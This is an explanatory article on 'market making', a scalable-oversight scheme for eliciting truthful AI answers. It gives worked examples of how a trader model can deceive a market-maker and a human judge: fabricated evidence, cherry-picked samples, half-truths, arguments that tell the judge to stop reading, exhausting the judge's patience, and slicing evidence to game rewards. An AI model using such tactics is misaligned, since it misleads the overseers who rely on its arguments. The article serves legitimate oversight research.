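# Defending a market maker against false and misleading claims in AI truth-elicitation schemes

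## What is the market maker, and who tries to move its price?

Some proposals for getting true answers out of AI systems are set up like a market. One model, the market maker, posts a probability that a claim is true, which serves as the price. Another model, the trader, earns a reward by writing arguments that make the market maker revise this probability. This gives the trader a reason to find whatever is relevant, so the price should settle at a well-informed answer. But the trader is rewarded for any change, and a false or misleading argument can move the price as far as a sound one.

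These proposals belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the aim as using language models to answer factual questions "that no human could otherwise answer". Bowman accepts that a method may fail on many questions, as long as people can trust the answers it does appear to draw out.

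The difficulty is mild when somebody can look up the answer later, as with a bet on an election, because a developer can then reward a model for accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, write that a formula can value information by checking forecasts against ground truth, but that a human has to judge when there is no ground truth. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, relies on such human judgment, and the ratings can reflect only what the raters know. The AI is in the position of a seller who knows more than the buyer, a situation economists call a "market for lemons".

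Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes the same predicament in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, using the example of an employer whose staff are much cleverer than they are. The employer can test different layouts for a chip's components and pay for the best, but can't test whether an AI the staff design shares the employer's values, because an AI with other values could behave well for as long as anyone was watching. The employer therefore ends up paying for proposals that sound good, and the staff focus on making them sound good. Christiano suggests hiring a second team and paying it to convince the employer that the first team's idea is bad.

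Debate is a way of training AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who picks a winner. Market making is a similar method that has a critic but no fixed sides.

### The training loop

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed a scheme with two models and a human judge, H. One model, M, is the market maker, and the other, Adv (short for "adversary"), is the trader. In the simplest version, the models train on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain bridge design is safe.

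1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and posts a price, p_t. This is M's prediction of the probability that the judge will give to the claim at the end of the procedure.
2. Adv reads the same material and writes an argument, choosing whatever it expects to shift M's price furthest. Adv can query M while it writes, and so can find out how M would respond to a draft.
3. The argument joins the transcript, and M posts a revised price, p_{t+1}.
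4. The two models repeat these steps until the price stops changing or a set number of rounds runs out.
5. The judge reads the question with all of Adv's arguments and states a final probability, p*.
6. The training algorithm adjusts both models according to how well each did, and moves on to the next question.

After many questions, the developers keep M and discard Adv. By then, when asked about a new bridge, M should have learned to immediately give the probability that the judge would reach after hearing every argument, without anyone having to write the arguments out. Hubinger thinks Adv is of little use by itself because M learns to expect an argument as soon as it works, and so Adv's target keeps changing.

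M's output is a forecast of the judge's opinion of the bridge, not an opinion of its own. The trader is present only during training. If it convinces the judge of a falsehood, the harm comes later, because M has learned to predict the opinion of a judge who believed it.

The scheme extends beyond yes-or-no questions. For open questions, M produces a probability distribution over all the answers the judge might write, and Adv tries to change that distribution. Hubinger argues that this is an advantage over debate, because a debate on an open question shows the judge only the two most convincing positions, one from each debater, while Adv can push in any direction and so should eventually raise every position that could convince the judge. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classifies market making as a variant of debate in which the debater's goal is to change the judge's belief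 as much as possible.

### What each model earns

A loss is a number that training pushes down. M's loss at each step is

L_M = −p* log p_t − (1−p*) log(1−p_t)

and Adv's is

L_Adv = −|p_{t+1} − p_t|.

M's formula is a scoring rule, which rewards or penalises a forecaster according to how its stated probability compares with the settlement. The settlement is whatever the price finally has to match, such as the result in a bet on an election or the judge's final opinion in Hubinger's scheme. M uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which statisticians call proper because a forecaster does best by stating exactly the probability it expects the settlement to bear out.

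Suppose the judge ends at p* = 0.8. With natural logarithms, M's loss is about 1.03 at a price of 0.3, 0.50 at 0.8, and 0.64 at 0.95. The loss is lowest when the price matches the judge's 0.8, but it is still above zero because the judge is only 80 percent sure.

If one argument from Adv moves M's price from 0.3 to 0.8, Adv's loss is −0.5, which is a reward of 0.5. Adv would get the same reward for an argument that lowered the price from 0.8 to 0.3.

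Neither formula includes the truth about the bridge. M's formula depends on the judge's opinion, and Adv's depends on two successive prices. Adv's reward is still tied indirectly to the judge, and most of the hope for the scheme's honesty rests on that tie. A well-trained M should move its price only when it expects an argument to have a lasting effect on the judge's conclusion. If M expects the judge to reject an argument later, that argument should leave the price unchanged and earn Adv nothing.

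### Paying a liar to change one's mind

Hubinger's post credits the idea of paying for changed minds to Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagines a buyer with a binary question, such as whether to follow a certain plan, and an informant who holds a great deal of evidence. The buyer can verify that each piece of evidence is real but not that the informant has shown all of it, and a selective informant can probably make a case for either side.

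Grace's solution is to pay the informant every time the buyer changes their mind within a fixed period. If the buyer holds the wrong conclusion near the end of the period, the informant can earn one more payment by showing the remaining evidence, which would reverse it. So an informant who wants to earn the most has to leave the buyer with the conclusion that the whole body of evidence supports, though perhaps without having shown every piece. A buyer could cheat by privately learning the truth and refusing to admit to a change of mind. To prevent this, Grace has the buyer commit in advance to acting, or betting, on whatever belief they officially hold when the period ends.

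Grace's liar can leave things out but cannot make things up. Hubinger's Adv writes free text, and the basic loop does not guarantee that the judge can check any of it. So the argument that works for Grace's liar does not fully apply to Adv.

Hubinger reports that Christiano examined Grace's scheme and eventually judged it untenable even on its own terms, because an informant who plans ahead will split the evidence into tiny pieces and earn a reward for each. Under Hubinger's reward, the extra earnings come from reversals in the listener's probability. Suppose an informant has ten pieces of evidence, five that each raise the probability by 0.1 and five that each lower it by 0.1. If the informant shows them all at once, they cancel and earn nothing. If the informant shows them one at a time, alternating between the two kinds, the probability moves by 0.1 ten times and the informant earns 1.0,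 although the listener ends up where they began. Splitting a steady rise into stages earns nothing extra, since a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 earns 0.5 however many stages it takes.

Hubinger's answer is to require a myopic trader, one that counts only its reward for the present step. A myopic Adv has no motive to save material for another round, and should disclose at once everything that pushes in its chosen direction. He calls the requirement "more of a feature than a bug", because nearly every proposal of this kind needs some form of myopia and his needs a form that is easier to check. In debate, a system may plan within one debate but not across debates, so an inspector has to work out how far ahead it plans. In market making, any planning beyond the current step is a violation. How to verify myopia in a real model was an open problem when he wrote. Even a perfectly myopic trader gives only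 the evidence for the direction it has chosen, so evidence for the other side has to wait for a later round.

### Why a stable price is supposed to mean something

The name of the scheme comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the claim comes true costs p dollars, and a share that pays $1 if it turns out false costs 1−p. A trader has a small budget b, too small to affect the price by buying. But this trader has an unusual power, which is to take actions that change how likely the claim is. If an action would change the true probability from p to q, the trader can buy the right shares beforehand and expect a profit of

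b(q − p)/p if q is above p, or b(p − q)/(1 − p) if q is below p.

With a price of 0.3 and a budget of $30, an action that raises the probability to 0.8 yields a profit of $50, and one that lowers it to 0.1 yields about $8.57. In both directions, the profit grows with the distance between the old and new probabilities. Hubinger's reward for Adv also grows with this distance, but at the same rate in both directions.

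Suppose the price in such a market is steady, even though traders with this power are looking for a profit. If some available action would shift the probability, a trader could buy shares, take the action and profit. A steady price therefore suggests that no such opportunity remains, and that the price already reflects everything the traders could do, including actions they have not taken.

In Hubinger's scheme, the event is "the judge will say yes" and the actions are arguments. A steady price then represents what the judge would believe after hearing all possible arguments on every side. He calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, the philosophical term for a state in which further reflection would no longer change one's view. He notes that the analogy is imperfect because the loop runs for a limited number of rounds, while the ideal market has no such limit. He leaves a second gap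 to the training process. A steady price shows only that this particular Adv can't find an argument that would move it, so the price will stay steady even if there is a decisive objection that Adv never finds.

### A formula that takes bets

The term "market maker" was already used in finance and prediction markets for a party that is always ready to buy or sell. In online prediction markets, that party is often a formula. The best-known is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson described in 2002. It sets the price according to the bets traders have placed so far. Because it doesn't read arguments or predict a judge's conclusions, traders can move its price only by betting, at a cost that depends on how far they move it.

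Language models can trade in such markets too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) has copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, bet through an LMSR on questions with two possible answers. Honest traders are told to find the truth and bet on it, while adversaries are told to find the truth and bet against it. A more careful adversary sits out any round in which the true answer's price is already above a threshold. The most effective threshold was 0.65.

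These adversaries lose their stakes if they push the price the wrong way and the market settles on the true answer, whereas Hubinger's Adv loses nothing if its argument later proves false. The risk of loss protects the market only if there is an outcome to settle on. The questions that scalable oversight is about may never have one, so Hubinger's scheme settles on a person's opinion.

Writers on the subject sometimes confuse the two arrangements. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, introduce market making as a system in which models buy and sell according to their beliefs and the price reflects the collective view. But in their experiments no model buys or sells. One model plays M, and a second copy plays a trader that writes arguments to shift M's stated probability as far as it can. There is also no judge, because the experimenters compare M's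 last verdict with the known answers to benchmark questions. They also credit the proposal to Cameron Holmes, who in fact built a toy version of Hubinger's scheme for a 2024 course. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* showed that openly available language models can play the parts, but left out the training steps. Gho and colleagues list "defending the market maker against false claims" among the practical challenges still open, and their own tests assume that both models take part in good faith.

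### What a defence has to achieve

The price has converged when further arguments no longer change it. Convergence is the natural sign that the loop has finished, but it is a poor test of whether the answer is right.

Part of the problem is how experimenters detect convergence. Gho and colleagues stop after ten verdicts from M, or earlier if its last three prices lie within 0.2 of one another. Prices of 0.46, 0.55 and 0.64 would pass, although they have just crossed from "probably false" to "probably true" and are still rising. A fixed number of rounds, which the survey's account of the scheme uses, can also be too few for a hard question. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked what M would do with a question as hard for its judge as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" would have been for an educated person in 1690. After a few rounds of argument, such a judge's opinion would depend more on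 temperament and background than on the merits. Hubinger replied that he intended convergence as the stopping rule, and that nobody could really say how M would behave on a question that took longer to settle than any in its training.

Genuine convergence can also mislead. Another commenter pointed out that a judge whose mind no longer changes may still be wrong, and Hubinger agreed that the danger was real. He wrote that some bad arguments might convince people more than any good argument does, even after they have heard every possible counterargument.

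A defence should therefore aim for the price to end where the full evidence puts it, rather than for the price to stay still. Let K be everything the AI knows that bears on the question. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say the ideal mechanism would lead the AI to supply the information most valuable to the human, judged against all of K rather than only the part the human has seen. They also frame this as asking what the buyer would do if she were as smart as the AI. Meeting this standard means that the trader has not shifted the result by selecting or inventing evidence. The answer can still be wrong, because evidence can be incomplete or unrepresentative by chance, and a claim that deserves a probability of 0.8 will be false one time in five.

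The losses in the basic loop do not enforce this standard, and they can work against it. Suppose the full evidence supports a probability of only 0.2 that the bridge is safe, but an unanswered misleading argument has left the judge at 0.8. M gets the minimum loss of 0.50 if it posts 0.8 and a loss of about 1.33 if it posts 0.2, so training will push it toward the judge's mistake.

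## Why would a trader argue for something false or misleading?

The trader earns as much for raising the price as for lowering it by the same amount, whether or not its argument is true. At a price of 0.5, it could earn up to 0.5 in either direction. But once the price is close to the right answer, most of the room for movement is in the wrong direction. If the bridge is safe and the market maker already gives that a probability of 0.9, a sound argument that the bridge is safe can earn the trader at most 0.1, while a false argument that it is unsafe could earn up to 0.9.

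Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, considered the extreme case of this in a comment on *AI safety via market making*. If M reported the true answer from the start and never moved, the trader would earn nothing, so the trader would earn more from any argument that shifted the judge even slightly than from honesty. Shah also doubted that M would have a stable answer, because for every answer, even a true one, the trader could probably write something that leads the judge to a different one.

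Gho and colleagues concede that rewarding the largest shift may produce deceptive arguments. They suggest that M's ability to scrutinise earlier arguments partly offsets the problem, but they did not test this. Their M and trader are also the same model, so the trader knows nothing that M doesn't, whereas scalable oversight is meant for the harder case where the trader knows more than the judge.

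A trader profits more from a manipulation if M takes it at face value, as M might early in training. With practice, M may learn to discount the kinds of arguments that the judge later drops.

### Outright lies

The simplest manipulation is to make something up. The trader might write that the bridge failed a load test last year when it knows the bridge passed. A lying trader can invent whatever evidence would move the price most, while an honest one can use only the evidence that exists. Because Adv can query M while it writes, it can try several inventions and submit the most effective one.

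*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate mathematically and leaves out lies. The judge in the model can check any one fact per debate, so a debater has no incentive to lie, since the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can test it and impose a penalty. Hubinger's basic loop has no such check or penalty. If a later argument exposes the lie, Adv keeps the reward it earned by lying and earns a second one for the correction.

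Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also assume that an AI cannot directly give a false value for a fact, but they suggest accounting for lies by treating a statement as evidence about what the AI says. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the bridge failed a load test. The AI would always report a real failure, but would also report a failure half the time when the bridge had passed. If the AI reports a failure, the judge should raise the probability only to 0.18, but a judge who takes the AI at its word would raise it to 1. The lie therefore misleads the judge to the extent that the judge underestimates how often the AI lies.

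A trader can also quote one of M's own mistaken answers as evidence for another, so that the errors prop each other up.

### True facts, badly chosen

The informant in *How to buy a truth from a liar* can mislead the buyer using only real evidence, by choosing which evidence to show. In an example from Shah, a judge wants the sum of 100 numbers but can't read the whole list. The trader writes that it "randomly sampled 2 of the 100 numbers", found 20 and 30, and therefore expects a sum of 25 × 100 = 2500. It actually picked two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1000.

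The judge can check that both numbers are on the list, but can't tell from them that the other 98 average less than 10. Shah's trader does tell one lie, when it calls the sample random. A more careful trader would show the judge 20 and 30 without saying how it chose them, and let the judge assume they were typical. The judge would still estimate 2500, even though everything the trader said was true.

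*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) also separates choosing evidence from fabricating it. In its market, traders can bet on a question such as which of two AI models is better at a task, and can submit test questions as evidence. When the market has collected enough test questions, it picks the winning model at random, with odds that favour the one that answered more of them correctly. The main analysis lets traders withhold evidence but not tamper with it, and leaves fabrication to a separate verification step.

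Suppose this market closes at 20 questions, and one trader holds eight. Only model A answers four of them correctly, and only model B answers the other four correctly. Everybody else's questions split evenly between the models. If the trader submits all eight, the models tie at ten each and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If the trader submits only the four that favour A, other people's questions fill the remaining places and A wins more questions than B, 12 to 8. With the randomness set at a moderate level (a "temperature" of 0.2 in Hossain and colleagues' formula), A's chance of winning rises to 73 percent. Every question is genuine, so a check for fabricated evidence would find nothing. The researchers worry that evidence selected this way no longer represents what the crowd knows.

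### A fact without its context

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a small example in which a seller of information does better by leaving out the context. Their version is abstract, but the numbers fit a story about bridges. The claim is that a certain bridge will fail its next inspection. Out of 480 similar bridges:

- 450 have no reported crack, and 36 of these fail.
- 20 have a reported crack and no further survey, and 10 of these fail.
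- 10 have a reported crack that a survey found to be shallow, and 2 of these fail.

Of the 480 bridges, 48 fail, so the price starts at 0.1. Of the 30 bridges with a crack, 12 fail, so news of a crack raises the price to 0.4. Of the ten where a survey found the crack to be shallow, two fail, so adding the survey lowers the price to 0.2. The seller knows about both the crack and the survey.

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gave the event probability x scores ln x if it happens and ln(1−x) if it doesn't. Suppose the seller is paid the improvement in the buyer's score. If the bridge fails, revealing only the crack earns the seller ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 = ln 4, or about 1.39. Revealing the survey too earns ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 = ln 2, or about 0.69, so the seller earns twice as much by withholding the survey.

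The buyer doesn't yet know whether the bridge will fail, so a fairer calculation averages each reward over both outcomes, using the buyer's probability after reading. Both rewards then shrink, to about 0.31 for the crack alone and 0.04 for both facts, but the half-truth now earns about seven times as much as both facts, instead of twice as much.

The half-truth also leaves the buyer worse off than silence would. If the chance of failure is 0.2, as the full evidence implies, a forecast of 0.4 scores about 0.05 worse on average than the original 0.1, while a forecast of 0.2 scores about 0.04 better. A seller who was paid only after the inspection result came in would expect to lose by mentioning only the crack. The seller profits from the half-truth because the buyer values the information before hearing the context.

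Hubinger's reward has the same flaw. If M takes the crack at face value, the trader earns |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.3 for mentioning only the crack, and |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.1 for mentioning both the crack and the survey.

### Getting the last word

Another commenter on Hubinger's post, Ofer, described an argument that gives the judge an opinion as far as possible from M's price and persuades the judge to read nothing further. In the bridge case, it might claim that the design has a fatal flaw and that all later arguments are attempts to hide it. If M predicts that this will work, its price might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and stay there. The trader would earn 0.8 in one round, and the price would have converged because the judge would read no later arguments. A third commenter imagined M telling the judge to run out of the room. No real person would have to leave, since M's price depends only on what it predicts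 the judge would do.

Unusually, a better market maker does not protect against this manipulation. M can learn to discount an argument that judges tend to abandon after reading the replies, but a judge who has stopped reading won't see the replies. The more accurately M predicts this judge, the further it will move its price. Ofer noted that debate appears to have the same weakness.

A trader can get a similar result by tiring the judge out. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model has patience for only a limited number of facts. A dishonest debater can raise a real but harmless problem and force the opponent to use a turn explaining why it is harmless. If the debater does this often enough, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

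A fixed number of rounds creates the same opportunity in the last round. Kovařík and Carey observe that debaters can make much bolder claims when they are certain the opponent won't get to respond. In one version of Hubinger's loop, the reward for Adv's last argument is the gap between M's last price and the judge's actual final opinion. Since nobody will answer that argument, Adv has an incentive to make it as persuasive as it can and no reason to save anything for later.

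### Slicing, planting and correcting

A trader that looks ahead can also reveal its evidence in small pieces, as in Christiano's objection to Grace's scheme. Shah gives a version with coins. Someone flips 100 coins, 53 land heads, and the judge has to estimate the number of heads. The judge can look at only one coin at a time and counts every unseen coin as half a head, so the estimate starts at 50. If the trader could reveal all the coins at once, the estimate would move by 3. If it reveals them one by one, each coin moves the estimate by half a head, and the sizes of these movements add up to 50.

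Kovařík and Carey constructed a case in which the judge's belief swings even more. There are ten switches, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. The judge thinks each switch has only a 1 percent chance of being on, but in fact all ten are. The judge initially gives "odd" a probability of about 0.09. On learning that one switch is on, the judge expects the rest to be off and goes to 0.92. A second switch brings the judge back to 0.07, and the belief keeps alternating between high and low until the tenth switch brings it to 0. Under Hubinger's reward, a trader that reveals the switches one at a time would earn about 9.05 in total, while one that reveals them all together would earn 0.09. Every statement is true, and the judge reasons correctly throughout, although about a situation it had considered extremely improbable.

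In the bridge example, the trader can mention the crack first and correct the misleading impression later by mentioning the survey. It earns 0.3 when the price rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and another 0.2 when the survey brings the price down to 0.2. It makes 0.5 in total, compared with 0.1 for mentioning both facts together. The price ends up where it should, so somebody who looked only at the final answer would see nothing wrong. But if the rounds run out before the correction, the price stays at 0.4.

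This trick works because the trader is rewarded for absolute changes. If the reward were instead the change in the log score, calculated once the inspection result was known, the correction would cancel part of the earlier gain. For a bridge that failed, the trader would gain ln 4 for mentioning the crack and lose ln 2 for mentioning the survey. The total would be ln 2, the same as for mentioning both at once.

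### What myopia prevents

A myopic trader, Hubinger's remedy for slicing, also has no reason to plant an error in order to earn something later by removing it.

Suppose the price is 0.5, and the trader has a conclusive argument that would raise it to 0.9 and end the discussion. It also has a weak objection that would lower the price to 0.2 until the conclusive argument refuted it. A trader that plans ahead will start with the objection, because it earns 0.3 for the fall and then 0.7 for the rise to 0.9, or 1.0 in total. A myopic trader will start with the conclusive argument, because it earns 0.4 immediately and the objection would earn only 0.3.

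Myopia doesn't help when the misleading argument also moves the price furthest. In the bridge example, the myopic trader mentions the crack and leaves out the survey, because leaving it out earns 0.3 rather than 0.1. If there is another round, it may then mention the survey for a reward of 0.2, making the same two moves as the trader that planned them. The judge hears about the survey only if there is another round and the trader has nothing more profitable to write.

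A myopic trader can even push the price further from the truth than a trader that slices its evidence. With ten pieces of evidence that cancel out, a trader that alternates between the two sides keeps the price within 0.1 of the correct value. A myopic trader presents all five pieces on one side at once and moves the price 0.5 away. In the ten-switch example, a myopic trader that can report on several switches in one argument does best by reporting that nine are on and omitting the tenth. The judge then gives "odd" a probability of 0.99, when the correct probability is 0.

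Myopia can also discourage a true argument that takes several steps. Kovařík and Carey discuss claims that are true only if many conditions all hold. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and the judge gives each bolt an independent 50% chance of being sound, so the price starts at 1/1024. Showing that all ten are sound would earn about 0.999, but if each argument can cover only one bolt, the first would earn about 0.001. A myopic trader would make a distracting argument instead if it earned even slightly more.

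Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about what counts as myopic. Shah pointed out that if there are far more coins than fit in the transcript, a trader could reveal a random coin on some rounds and stay silent on others. M could not predict what the judge would see, so each revealed coin would still move M's price, and the trader would keep earning something at every step. Shah considered this compatible with myopia, but Hubinger didn't, because the strategy earns reward only through its effect on what M has learned to predict. His myopic trader treats M as fixed and chooses the argument that would move M's price furthest now.

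Shah then asked how anyone would train such a trader. Hubinger proposed using a training method that gives no incentive to look further ahead and adding a constraint that actively favours myopia, though he said it was still pretty unknown whether this would work. Shah guessed that the coin example would not converge to the truth even with unlimited data. The training method probably matters here, because one that kept whichever trader had earned the most over a long run would favour Shah's randomising trader, while one that adjusted each argument against the current M would not directly favour it. In either case, somebody would have to check that the finished trader was myopic by examining how it chooses its arguments as well as their content.

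### Lies, half-truths and honest mistakes

Suppose a trader writes, "Inspectors reported a crack in this bridge", and the price goes from 0.1 to 0.4. The trader may be lying, knowing that there was no such report. The report may exist, but the trader may be misleading the judge by leaving out a survey that found the crack to be shallow. Or the trader may have confused this bridge with another and believe what it wrote. The reward is 0.3 in all three cases, so the reward does not favour one kind of trader over another during training.

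The difference affects which defences work. A judge who looks up the inspection report will catch the lie and the mistake, but not the half-truth, because the report exists. A later argument that mentions the survey will correct the half-truth, provided that somebody knows about the survey and has a reason to bring it up. Questioning the trader or examining its internal workings might expose the lie, because the trader's knowledge contradicts what it wrote, and might reveal that the trader knew about the survey. It would not expose the mistake, because the trader believes what it wrote.

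Making traders stake money also fails to deter a trader that is sincerely wrong, because it expects to win. The stake can deter lies and half-truths if the price eventually settles on the inspection result, since a trader that knowingly misleads can then expect to lose its money.

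## Will later arguments undo an earlier falsehood?

The main defence in Hubinger's scheme is that a lie should earn the trader nothing if somebody will later refute it. Suppose M gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a bridge is safe, and the trader invents a failed load test. The defence should work as follows.

1. Early in training, M believes the invention and drops its price from 0.9 to 0.1. The trader earns 0.8.
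2. In a later round, the trader produces a certificate showing that the bridge passed. The price returns to 0.9, and the trader earns another 0.8.
3. The judge reads both arguments, disregards the lie and ends at 0.9.
4. The training algorithm compares each of M's prices with the judge's 0.9. M's loss at a price of 0.1 is about 2.08, and it would have been about 0.33 if M had stayed at 0.9. Training therefore pushes M to stay put when it reads a claim of this kind.
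5. Once M has learned to do so, the lie no longer moves the price and earns nothing.
6. Training stops reinforcing lies, and the trader turns to arguments that will still count at the end.

Hubinger gave the core of this argument in the comments on *AI safety via market making*, in reply to Shah's example of the non-random sample. The sample may mislead the judge at first, but with enough training the trader gains nothing from it "as long as there is another argument which de-convinces them".

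The argument assumes that a refutation exists, that it fits in the transcript, that the judge accepts it, and that M has learned to expect it. The last assumption matters least for the final answer. If the judge accepts a refutation that M did not predict, M's price fluctuates during training and the trader makes some profit by lying, but the judge still ends at 0.9, and M learns to post 0.9. If the judge never sees a refutation, or rejects one, M learns to predict the judge's mistake.

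A false claim may have no refutation. If the inspectors kept no records of their load tests, the judge can only weigh the trader's later claim against its earlier one. Hubinger thought that suitable arguments probably exist, and suggested one that tells the judge to follow a procedure guaranteed to give the right answer. Shah didn't think it reasonable to assume that a judge could find such a procedure for every question.

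Shah also objected that the refutation has to fit in the transcript along with everything else. Hubinger replied that it can be very short if the trader can cite M. The trader could write that M's most likely answer to "Should the judge be convinced by this argument?" is no, so the judge should ignore the argument. Shah granted that this makes the scheme extremely powerful if the judge trusts M and training doesn't break down. But the short refutation is only as reliable as M's answer to that question, and M has to learn that answer from a judge who either saw the full reasons or trusted another of M's answers.

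### Who writes the refutation?

In the basic loop, the trader that told the lie also has to write the refutation, which it does because the correction moves the price. But the more confidently M expects the correction, the less the correction moves the price, and the less reason the trader has to write it.

Suppose the lie is in the transcript and one round is left. If the trader produces the certificate, the judge ends at 0.9, and if it writes something irrelevant, the judge ends at 0.1. If M were sure the trader would produce the certificate, M would stay at 0.9. Producing it would then earn nothing, while holding it back would earn 0.8, the distance between the judge's final opinion and M's price. If M were sure the certificate would not appear, M would drop to 0.1, and producing it would earn 0.8. Neither case is stable, because the trader would gain by doing the opposite of what M expected.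 The only stable outcome is for M to post 0.5 and the trader to produce the certificate half the time, since the trader then earns 0.4 either way. The lie has still moved the price from 0.9 to 0.5, and it fools the judge half the time.

Extra rounds make the lie much less profitable. By the same reasoning, the price is 0.7 with two rounds left after the lie and 0.8 with three. The trader therefore earns 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1 from the lie with one, two or three rounds left, and the chance that the judge never sees the certificate falls from a half to a quarter to an eighth. With three rounds left, the trader earns no more from the lie than it could from the best honest argument, which can raise the price only from 0.9 to 1. These figures assume that the trader is myopic and has nothing more profitable to write, and that M has learned exactly how often the trader corrects itself. Under those assumptions,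 the refutation argument is badly wrong for a short exchange but becomes nearly right as rounds are added.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a reward that does not shrink when people expect the refutation. In their "marginal value mechanism", which they present as a generalisation of market making, copies of an AI take turns contributing information. After each contribution, the human evaluator notes what she would decide. Once she has seen them all, she estimates how much each contribution improved her decision and rewards the copy that made it.

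The cracked bridge, with probabilities taken from an abstract example of theirs, shows the difference. The evaluator first puts the chance of failure at 0.1, then at 0.4 after learning of the crack, and at 0.2 after also learning of the reassuring survey. If one copy mentions only the crack and the next adds the survey, she ends at 0.2 and uses that probability to score both contributions. Mentioning the crack made her forecast worse, so it scores about −0.05, while adding the survey scores about +0.09. A copy that mentioned both facts at once would have scored about +0.04, so the half-truth is no longer rewarded.

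Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if the copies are perfectly rational, the threat of refutation under this rule makes the first copy give information that no later copy could profitably extend. The later copies then stay silent. The first copy's information need not be the best available, since a better claim may take too many resources to defend. The proof also assumes that every copy knows the same things and foresees how the others will respond, which training may or may not achieve.

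### What silence gives away

Half-truths are harder for M to discount than lies, because everything in them is correct. Expecting more evidence after reading about the crack does not help M unless it can also predict which way that evidence will point. Of the bridges with a reported crack, two thirds have had no survey and fail half the time, while one third have had a reassuring survey and fail one time in five. Their average failure rate is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If M can predict only that more context is coming, it should therefore leave its price at 0.4, and the trader still earns 0.3 for the half-truth.

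M can do better if it knows what evidence the trader has. Suppose M knows that the trader has the bridge's complete inspection file. If the file contained no survey, the trader would show all of it, because that would raise the price to 0.5 and earn the trader 0.4. So if the trader mentions only the crack, M can infer that it is hiding a survey and should set the price at 0.2. The trader then earns 0.1, the same as it would by disclosing the survey too.

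M could learn from many training questions, without working it out by logic, that the judge tends to end at 0.2 when an argument mentions only a crack. This works only if the judge does end at 0.2, either by drawing the same conclusion from the trader's silence or by hearing about the survey later. If the judge does neither, M's best forecast is still 0.4.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applies this logic to sellers. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100, and can be vague about the number but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst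 that the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but not misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when data is missing, the buyer treats the omission as very bad news, so the salesman discloses everything. In another version of the game, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

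These sellers always want a higher price, but Hubinger's trader profits from price movement in either direction. So M should assume that whatever the trader left out would have made the movement smaller, rather than assume the worst.

The ban on lying is a bigger obstacle. Grossman's seller can guarantee a diamond's weight because the buyer can have it weighed afterwards and return it, but there may be no such test for a trader's claims about a bridge.

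Unravelling also requires buyers to be sure that the seller has the information. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can fail without this certainty, because a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses and sellers whose knowledge is in doubt.

In the bridge example, let q be the probability that the trader has the whole file, and suppose that otherwise it knows only about the crack. A trader with a file that contains no survey will show it. The arguments that mention only the crack then come from traders who know nothing more and from traders who are hiding a survey, and the right price is

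((1 − q) × 0.4 + (q/3) × 0.2) / ((1 − q) + q/3).

This gives a price of 0.25 if the trader has the file nine times out of ten, and 0.35 if it has the file half the time. A trader that hides the survey earns 0.15 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, compared with 0.1 for telling the whole truth. Allowing for concealment also makes M's price too low when the trader has no more information, since the right price is then 0.4.

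This doubt is severe for a human judge, who can't tell what an AI knows and so can't interpret its silence. M may be better able to interpret it, particularly if M and the trader are copies of the same model, but M is still predicting the judge's opinion.

### Can training reach the truth?

Even if honest arguments are available and the judge would accept them, the two models may not learn to behave as the refutation argument predicts. Shah's main example was the earlier case with many more coins than the judge can look at.

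Suppose 530 of 1,000 coins landed heads. The judge looks at one coin per round for ten rounds and counts every unseen coin as half a head. M and the trader can see all the coins. If the trader reveals a random unseen coin each round, M can't know which coins will come up, so its best forecast of the judge's final estimate starts at about 500.3, just above 500 because heads are slightly more common. Each coin then moves the judge's estimate by 0.5 and M's forecast by about the same amount, so the trader earns roughly 0.5 per round. If M answered 530 from the start and stayed there, the trader would earn nothing, so the trader would have every reason to prefer the random strategy.

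Hubinger's objection, that a myopic trader would take M as fixed, draws on decision theory, the study of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. Shah's trader also considers that M, having been through training with it, will expect random behaviour. Hubinger did not want any myopic system to reason this way, because he thought a system capable of it could still be deceptive.

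Shah doubted that any amount of training would bring M to the truth here. In debate, by contrast, one side's gain is the other's loss, so Shah thought it possible to prove that training a system against itself reaches the game's equilibrium. Shah expected a similar proof for imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model. Market making lacks this structure because the trader optimizes only for the present step, while its arguments change what it will face at the next one.

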